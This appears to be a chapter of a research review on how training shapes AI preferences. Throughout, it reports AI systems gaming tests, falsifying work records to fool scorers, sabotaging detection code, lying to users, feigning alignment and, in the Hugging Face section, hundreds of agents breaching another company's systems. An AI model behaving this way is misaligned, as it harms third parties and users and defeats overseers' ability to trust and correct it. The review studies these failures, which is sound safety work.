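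Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can never locate the turning point in advance, because they cannot express the true goal as a formula. They consider the harmful form of Goodhart's law a plausible default if optimisation continues, and call for a firm limit on optimisation. The first claim is sound for a system like ChatGPT. The researchers in 2022 could predict the peak only because they could calculate a gold score for every answer. The second claim is weaker. It rests on an assumption about the tails of the errors, which nobody has measured for such broad goals, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails.

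The direction of the drift was much easier to predict than its size. Anyone who knew that people tend to approve of agreement could have expected a reward based on their approval to make the model more agreeable. The size of the increase would have depended on the weights of the signals and on how often the earlier model already flattered people. OpenAI could have measured the result before release by giving the new model a set of false or foolish claims and counting how often it endorsed them.

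## Language-model agents trained to complete tasks

Developers now also train language models as agents, which run commands, edit files and search the web over many steps. Where possible, they replace human approval with an automatic check. If the task is to write a program, a grader runs tests and gives a reward when they pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for the target, a program that works. Flattery can't make a test pass, so this proxy avoids the problem that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but an agent with access to a computer can sometimes tamper with the tests.

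Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it arises when a training task allows an unintended solution that earns a high reward. The reward reinforces that solution, but it may also strengthen a more general tendency. An agent could learn to do what the user wants, to pass the tests by any means, or to do whatever it expects the grader to like. All three earn the top score on a well-designed task, just as running to the coin and running to the end of the level did in CoinRun. An agent that can reach other computers has many more chances to show which one it learned than an agent that can only write code.

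### Coding models that learned to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. They started with a model trained to predict text and trained it further on invented documents that described ways to cheat, such as ending a program early with the signal for success so that the tests seem to have passed. They then applied reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from the training of one of Anthropic's earlier Claude models, using only tasks on which the tricks would work.

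The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests of honesty and safety unrelated to coding scores. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while having other goals. When they asked it to work on the code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts, and the detectors it produced were only 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat. Training on human feedback repaired its behaviour in ordinary conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in agent tasks.

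In some runs, the researchers prevented most of this without stopping the cheating, by adding a line to the training prompts stating that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75 to 90%. The actions and rewards were nearly the same with and without the added line, so the cheating alone cannot explain why misbehaviour spread. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether the cheating broke a rule.

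One possible explanation is that training changes the model's general disposition less when an instruction already accounts for the cheating, much like the blocking effect in the maze agents. In a related study on Anthropic's alignment blog, a model trained on prompts that requested cheating, paired with examples of it, did not learn to cheat without such a request.

The experiment shows that the spread can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does. The tricks it used had never occurred in the earlier Claude model's actual training. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the tricks to the model in advance and removed every task on which the tricks would fail.

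### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues named this kind of spread emergent misalignment in a paper published in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and receives code with security holes and no warning. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the trained model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

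When Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but had the user request it for a security class, the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. Permission had a similar effect in the Anthropic experiment. In both experiments, training on harmful output changed the model broadly only when the output also betrayed the user.

Training on a harmless habit can also have wider effects. Some of the same researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to express 19th-century opinions, such as that a woman's place is in the home. Models seem to learn many habits together from human writing, so strengthening one also strengthens others that usually accompany it. Astral Codex Ten recounts that some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, took this as good news. If a little bad training can make a model behave badly in general, a little good training might have a similarly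 broad effect, and developers would not have to teach every good act separately.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A developer could therefore get some warning, but would need access to the model's internals and examples of similar training.

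In an experiment from August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large Claude model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated security tests, it attacked other companies' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The version before this training never did this. But Hacker-Opus behaved normally when there was no sign of a grader. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that its answer would be graded.

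Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with the insecure-code experiment, where the misconduct had no clear boundary. Hacker-Opus behaved as if it had one set of habits for graded tasks and another for everything else. The experiments used different models and different data, so comparing them does not show which difference determines how far the misconduct spreads. Developers may find the bounded misconduct harder to notice, because ordinary safety tests would have found little wrong with Hacker-Opus.

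### Agents that learn from their own records

An agent's behaviour can also change without further training. Some agents keep a memory of past tasks and consult it later, or write small tools that they reuse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this kind of self-improvement "misevolution" when it leads to harmful results. They found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security holes into tools they later reused. The problems also affected agents built on leading models of the time, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

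Suppose a customer-service agent records how customers rated each conversation, and the conversations with refunds got the best ratings. The agent may start to offer refunds to people who only asked about delivery times. Its weights haven't changed, but if it served its first customers again with its memory intact, it would treat them differently. By the test of the girl who returns to her old school, this is a preference change, and deleting the memory would reverse it.

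Memory also makes testing before release less informative, because the developer tests an agent with an empty memory, while customers use one that has months of evidence in memory about what gets rewarded. Shao and colleagues say theirs is the first systematic study of the problem, so it is too early to tell how large the effect is in ordinary use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two long accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the latter, two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

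The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. Each task names a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to prove it can exploit that vulnerability by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions said that only the named vulnerability counted and that any other approach would fail. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its public products use. Many of the tasks were impossible because the named vulnerability could not be used to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40% were impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

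OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. According to METR, about 1,200 agents came to use this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which they obtained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

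About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. We cannot conclude from these shares that the research model was more inclined to attack, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it started.

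### What the agents sought and what they wrote

Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were looking for data that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's report also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions. METR reached a different conclusion. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task, and they could have stopped then if they had been looking only for the answer.

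The agents continued because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then looked for a general way to fool this scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, and an agent that just submitted its flag would have passed. The agents' efforts to satisfy a scorer they wrongly believed was in use are strong evidence that they cared about its verdict as well as the flag.

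Much of the evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least a fifth showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small tests of this. In the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, never a person. At least one agent refused to join after concluding that the activity it had found was malicious.

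The agents' behaviour towards each other is harder to explain by a wish for high scores. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might help the rest. Some of these agents had little time left, and others thought they could no longer pass because they had seen the flag too early and expected the scorer to notice. One that still had a large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent, which was about to submit its answer, had prepared a similar experiment but deleted it because the risk to its own task seemed too high. Plausibly, the agents put their own result first and helped others when they had little to lose.

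Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that an AI system that games its training may not want reward itself. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current task, but several similar motivations are about as plausible and carry different risks. An agent that sacrifices its own score so that hundreds of its copies can pass may have one of these other motivations.

This evidence has limits. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, made mistakes in the analysis and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. A chain of thought may also leave out some of what led to an action.

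### New options, training, imitation or a bad task

One explanation is that the agents had always been willing to pass a test by any available means, and a long run with internet access gave them new options. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, which is what greater optimisation pressure should produce. But new options alone cannot explain the behaviour, because the version of Claude from before the Hacker-Opus training had similar options in its simulations and never attacked anyone.

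The evidence for a change during training is stronger. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that cheating increased as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent that had no proper way to change the time on a social media post gave itself extra permissions on the computer, changed the time and also received a reward. In one of the runs, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply.

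Agents in training had also used improvised message boards since May, and the research model had trained during that period. The attack was therefore closer to the training distribution than it first appears. Its scale and victim were new, but the training had already included smaller versions of the behaviour and rewarded some of them. OpenAI wanted honest solutions but had unintentionally rewarded dishonest ones. This resembles Pope's account of ice cream, in which the learner correctly learns what the reward favours and the fault lies in the reward.

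A rising rate of cheating doesn't necessarily mean that agents have become more willing to cheat, because more capable agents also find more opportunities. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what a grader rewards, then put those beliefs in conflict with what users or developers wanted. If the documents say that graders like long comments in code and the user asks for short ones, the length of the comments shows whose wishes count for more. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. These versions often followed the grader's supposed preference, and later versions did so more often.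 Since neither choice requires special skill, greater ability is a less likely explanation for the increase. Nobody has published the same test for the model behind the July attack.

Imitation clearly made the attack larger. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it, and METR reports that many wrote about helping their peers. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, so some may have treated messages from strangers as instructions. The 90% figure may not apply to agents in general, because only those that had looked for an unofficial way out of their task were likely to find the board. The group therefore consisted largely of agents already inclined to cheat, and the tens of thousands of other agents never had to choose whether to join.

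Imitation also cannot explain how the behaviour began. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during security tests. Each of the seven runs involved a single agent, with no other agent to copy. The company attributed the incidents partly to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In a simulation, Hacker-Opus went ahead with an attack even after reading notes from an earlier agent that had stopped for ethical reasons.

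The last explanation is that the task was at fault. ExploitGym's instructions were clear about which approach counted, but the tasks were often impossible. Agents that could get the flag honestly mostly did not need the board. Unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

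In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions falsely told the agents that they had no internet access and did not say which systems they could attack. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers replayed the situation with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. It continued its attack when the researchers edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible, and stopped only when the proof that the systems were real was unambiguous. The poor instructions can explain much of Opus 4.7's behaviour but not that of Mythos 5.

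The explanations do not exclude each other, but experiments could estimate how much each contributes.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Old preference, new options | Give an earlier version of the model the same access | It attacks about as often, allowing for lower ability |
| Preference changed by training | Repeat the training without rewarding any cheating | The new model rarely attacks |
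| Imitation | Remove the other agents' messages, or replace them with refusals | Most attacks stop |
| Poorly specified task | Repair the impossible tasks, or accept "impossible" as an answer | Most attacks stop |

Hacker-Opus comes closest to the second experiment, and its result favours training as a cause. But it was a Claude model, and the researchers had deliberately collected the worst environments they could find. Anthropic also examined its ordinary training for the source of Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence. It found no single root cause, and the habit had not become more common during training. In a simulated version of the incident, severe harm occurred in roughly 30% of runs with newer models, compared with 80% with Mythos 5.

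The experiments may be difficult to arrange for OpenAI's research model. METR could not run the model, and OpenAI has since deactivated it and restricted access. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants such inquiries to answer questions including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether it appeared suddenly. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR that covers transcripts from outside the period of its incidents.

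A small change in context can also have a large effect. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its models attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Instructions could usually keep whatever preference training had left from affecting what the agents did. This is reassuring for current customers as long as those instructions are present and keep working.

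The July attack was partly foreseeable. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board, and decided that they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused the tests, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed on 7 July. People could have expected further incidents without a theory of preferences, but few would have guessed that 700 agents would attack another company to learn about a check that nobody was running.

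### Acemoglu's diagnosis

In an October 2026 essay for Social Europe, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, argues that reinforcement learning relentlessly optimises narrow, imperfect measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark results. He says this produces cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy, which he calls distorted intelligence. He thinks the attack may have come from a capable system that could not be properly steered or stopped, rather than from one that wants to take control from humans, as many people believe.

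Acemoglu also suspects a deeper cause in how companies train one large model on coding, then law, then mathematics, adjusting the same weights each time. Each new metric may add an ability while distorting the model's behaviour elsewhere. He admits that nobody can know this for sure, but the insecure-code experiment is an example, since narrow training changed answers about medicine and history.

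OpenAI's finding that training rewarded cheating supports the first part of his diagnosis. His remedies are less convincing. He recommends simpler metrics, because they should be harder to game, and models that each serve one well-defined field. But ExploitGym's real metric was about as simple as a metric can be, and the agents gamed it within hours. The tests also covered only one field, computer security, and the agents still harmed another company. Limiting a model to one field reduces the options it can reach but doesn't change its preferences. A model used only for legal work would have fewer opportunities to attack anyone, but if its training had rewarded winning by any means, it might invent a precedent or hide a document.

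## AI systems that change what people want

An AI system that deals with the same person every day can raise its score by changing what that person likes, as well as by deceiving them. Suppose a video service trains its recommender, the program that picks the next video, to maximise the hours people watch. One viewer enjoys cooking programmes and watches for an hour an evening. If a few weeks of angry political clips would make her want more of them and watch for two hours, training can favour the clips even though she disliked the first few.

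A service's optimisation can change a viewer's own preferences without anyone intending it, because her tastes are part of the environment in which reinforcement learning searches for high total reward. The service then learns from her new clicks, which seem to confirm that it gave her what she wanted.

### Rewards that depend on the person

The usual model of reinforcement learning has situations, actions, probabilities of moving between situations, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable *θ* for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action *a* affects both the next situation *s*′ and the next cognitive state *θ*′, with probability

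*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

Each cognitive state *θ* has its own reward function, *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which represents how a person in that state would rate the action *a*. The same person can therefore rate an action differently after a change of mind, and the model does not specify which rating should count. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if *θ* develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

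Suppose the recommender plans two evenings for the viewer and shows her the same kind of programme on both. Cooking programmes don't change her taste, but gossip or politics programmes change it after the first evening.

| Programme | Rating per evening by her old taste | Rating per evening by her later taste | Total by initial taste | Total moment by moment | Total by final taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
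| Cooking | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Celebrity gossip | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Angry politics | 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 20 |

Cooking is best by her initial taste. If we add up the ratings she gives each evening at the time, gossip is best, with 4 + 8 = 12. If we rate both evenings by her final taste, politics is best.

Developers choose among these standards implicitly. Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues liken training recommenders on clicks to using the moment-by-moment standard. They liken the usual form of RLHF to using the final standard, because people judge an answer after reading it. Training on a reward model fitted once, at the start, resembles using the initial standard.

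Under the initial standard, the system gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it can keep people as they are. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences might go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. The standard can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one after he has come to hate it.

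How far ahead a system adds up rewards also matters. In another of the paper's examples, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates the theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, leaving him alone for *n* steps earns 10*n*, and showing him the theories every time earns −100 + 100(*n* − 1). Leaving him alone therefore scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but converting him scores higher over three, by 100 to 30. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that when there are two cognitive states and a one-way change between them, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the best long-run average reward is higher after it than without it.

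A shorter planning horizon prevents Bob's conversion but encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, and each either led to undesirable influence in some example or was so cautious that it often allowed no action. The most cautious one permits a plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would find it at least as good as inaction. This protects Bob. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges. Her ratings match Bob's exactly, so the standard forbids the nudge too. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but object to converting Bob, and no rule based only on the ratings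 can allow one and forbid the other. A fuller description of each case might distinguish them, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down everything relevant.

### Clicks against stated wishes

The variable *θ* combines beliefs, tastes and the effects of how options are presented, which experiments should separate. A man who stops buying a brand of tuna because a chatbot told him it contains mercury has changed a belief, and he will probably buy it again if he learns that the claim was false. If a shopping app lists another brand first, his behaviour may change while his beliefs and tastes stay the same. A lasting change in preference would still be visible months later, after he had stopped using the app and learned the correct facts. Carroll and colleagues also think that a changed belief should generally not count as a changed reward function, although current methods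 of learning rewards do not separate the two.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether a recommender gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

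Readers judged the tweets selected by Twitter's ranking to be 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the recent tweets. If anger were normally distributed, the average selected tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The selected tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to political opponents, and they left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents. Overall, readers wanted to see the selected tweets slightly more than the recent ones, but they wanted to see the selected political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

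This is a gap between what people do and what they say they want, and it would appear even if nobody's tastes had changed. People may always have been drawn to angry posts. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Ranking each person's tweets by how much they said they wanted to see them did not remove the bias either. When Milli and colleagues tried this, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

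Longer experiments have found weaker effects on political hostility. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Andrew Guess and colleagues changed the ranking for some Facebook and Instagram users and found no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months. Such an experiment cannot detect a change that affects everyone, such as people learning to write angrier posts because the ranking rewards those posts.

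In 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported a more complicated result from an experiment with about 5,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Over seven weeks in 2023, people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. People who switched in the other direction did not move back. Neither group's party loyalty changed significantly. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after users switched to the chronological feed. The effect may have lasted only because users still followed these accounts. Testing whether their political preferences had changed would require restoring their old list of accounts as well as the chronological feed.

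### Training on users' ratings

A chatbot can adapt its behaviour to each person more closely than a feed can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error that only it could see. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged the drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

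The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the drug setting respond well to harmful encouragement, and gave those users descriptions that suggested they were gullible. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model, because the tests contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

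Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but made the model look better on the standard tests. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of travelling, because users who no longer wanted a ticket didn't mind not getting one. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

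The researchers simulated the users and wrote in their weaknesses, so the experiment shows that training can find susceptible people if they exist, but not how many there are. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over ten steps was too unstable to show whether a chatbot would learn slower forms of influence. Five months later, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update suggested that ratings from real users can also favour flattery.

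### Flattery and persuasion

People may come to rely on a chatbot that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

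In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed it to treat each person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Compared with people told they were unjustified, those told they were justified rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% better and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again.

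Because the comparison chatbot disapproved of everyone, the experiment measures the difference between approval and disapproval. Comparison with a neutral adviser might have shown a smaller gap. The study recorded what people intended to do after one conversation but did not check whether they apologised. The version in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

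A follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), studied longer use. Participants talked with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks, and sycophantic advice made their interactions with other people seem more effortful and less satisfying over time. This is closer to a change in what people want, since someone who finds friends tiring may start to prefer the chatbot. Researchers would need to check again after people had stopped using the chatbot to see whether the change lasts.

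Chatbots can also change views that people already hold. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

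Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In the first experiment, the AI had replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI won mainly by supplying more information.

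The result is therefore mostly about what people believe. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after reading fifty accurate facts may want exactly what she wanted before, and few people would call this manipulation. If the facts are wrong, she has a legitimate complaint, but mainly about what she was led to believe. The last experiment measured behaviour, and AI systems raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. However, a single donation does not show that the donor has become more generous.

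Some effects on belief last. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and that the effect had not faded two months later. In a 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that about 40% of the original effect remained. These experiments did not test whether people wanted different things in life after they stopped using the system, so there is much less evidence for lasting preference change than for persuasion.

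### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order a burger. One argument for obeying her is that adults may change their minds, and a machine that overrules them is paternalistic. But respecting only current preferences gives no grounds for objecting to a company that changed them last week. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) generalises this objection, arguing that if preferences form partly through interaction with AI, satisfying expressed preferences does not show that a system respects people, because it may have gained their agreement by shaping what they want.

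An AI could instead serve the preferences a person would have on reflection. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This could explain why the assistant should refuse the burger, if Alice would side with her earlier self after thinking it over. It also gives a reason to discount Bob's enthusiasm, if he would reject his new views after learning how he got them.

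But nobody can observe these ideal preferences. The assistant would have to estimate them, and the estimate might be wrong or might suit the company that built the assistant. Reflection also starts from the views a person already has, so Bob might reflect for years and remain a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues add that a system that knew the right preferences could still move people away from them, as the poet's assistant did.

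In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms that the people affected would negotiate to suit its social role. They reject preferences as the foundation of alignment, and criticise the view that a system should maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences, or of everyone's preferences added together.

Human professions already work partly like this. A good literature teacher deliberately changes what her pupils enjoy reading, and hardly anyone objects, because this is part of her job and she does it openly. A doctor may urge a patient to exercise but may not invent a diagnosis to frighten him. Such norms cover the method of influence as well as its result. They can also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, since a personal trainer's job is to encourage people, while a news service should not try to convert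 its readers.

This seems the most promising of the three answers for everyday systems, but preferences still matter. The nudge is acceptable partly because Diana agreed to have a trainer, and she should be able to dismiss it. The proposal is weakest where no settled role exists. People have had centuries to work out what a doctor may do, but only a few years to consider a companion chatbot that remembers every conversation, and the chatbot's maker currently writes most of the rules.

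### When AI systems carry the culture

The people who negotiate such norms get many of their ideas from their culture, which AI systems increasingly help to write, select and pass on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over their culture, economy and governments through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

The cultural part of the argument starts from the fact that songs, religions and other ideas have spread only when people learned them and taught them to others. Selection between cultures therefore tended to favour ideas that helped the people who held them. If AI systems come to create much of the culture, choose who sees it and respond to it themselves, ideas could spread because they suit those systems, and their effect on people would matter less. Hanson worries that selection between cultures has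 become too weak, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that it will continue but favour something other than human interests.

Suppose, for example, that people on a dating app let AI assistants write their messages and choose which incoming messages to answer. A style of courtship that worked well between assistants would spread even if the couples it produced were unhappy. Young people who had never known another style might think it normal. They could still write their own messages, but those who did would get fewer replies.

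The danger would grow if the same thing happened in several areas at once. People who have lost economic influence may find it harder to defend their political influence, and they would be less inclined to try in a culture that treats human judgement as quaint. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for more research, regulation and international coordination to prevent this.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a substantial assumption, because severe unemployment or political conflict could cut investment in AI or lead voters to restrict it while they still can.

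There is also little direct evidence for the cultural mechanism so far. The experiments on flattery and persuasion show that AI systems can influence individuals. But people still supply most of the clicks and ratings that decide which systems succeed, so human preferences have some influence over the process, though less if the systems also shape those preferences. Researchers could test the argument by tracking whether ideas that spread mainly between AI systems later become common among people, and whether those people are better or worse off for adopting them.

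## Whether the pattern extends to AI more capable than people

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Nobody has built one, so there are no records of what it would choose. Yudkowsky and Soares still predict that if anyone builds one with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Their argument, mostly in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the book's online supplements, has roughly five premises.

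1. Training rewards behaviour and leaves open which preferences produce it.
2. Many preferences fit the rewarded behaviour, so training will probably leave a mixture that nobody intended.
3. Greater ability brings options that the training distribution never contained, and the same mixture can lead to very different choices there.
4. By a slightly wrong preference, the best of these options lie far from anything people want or could survive.
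5. Correction may come too late, because a system with enough power to act on its preferences can also stop people from changing them.

People would die as a side effect, when the system used the matter and energy they depend on for something else.

Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together 59% (0.9⁵). To be 90% sure of all five, they would need to give each about 98%. Yudkowsky distrusts such calculations because people who split a claim into many steps tend to rate each step too low and forget other routes to the same result. Still, the calculation gives an idea of how much confidence the book's title requires. The philosopher William MacAskill, who criticised the book in a short review, puts the risk between 1 and 10% and considers even that enormously important.

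### What good behaviour reveals about preferences

In one of the book's online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, or it may instead like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Most likely it has picked up several such preferences, and painting the barn is the behaviour that balances them. Yudkowsky and Soares see the friendliness of current chatbots as a similar balance, which a change in the system's intelligence or inputs could upset.

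The experiments with CoinRun and with coloured shapes in mazes support the first two premises on a small scale, since agents that behaved identically in training later made different choices. They don't show that the intended preference will be missing from the mixture. Yudkowsky and Soares base that claim on the idea that training builds in whatever produces useful behaviour most easily. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of squirrels. A squirrel that stored food because it understood winter would need a far more sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters before any such brain evolved. They evolved a compulsion to hide nuts instead, and a few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. Beavers likewise plug holes where they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent.

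In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith answers that language models have a concept of honesty or helpfulness before developers start to reward either, because they first learn to predict a vast amount of human writing. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have attached human desires to inclusive genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently.

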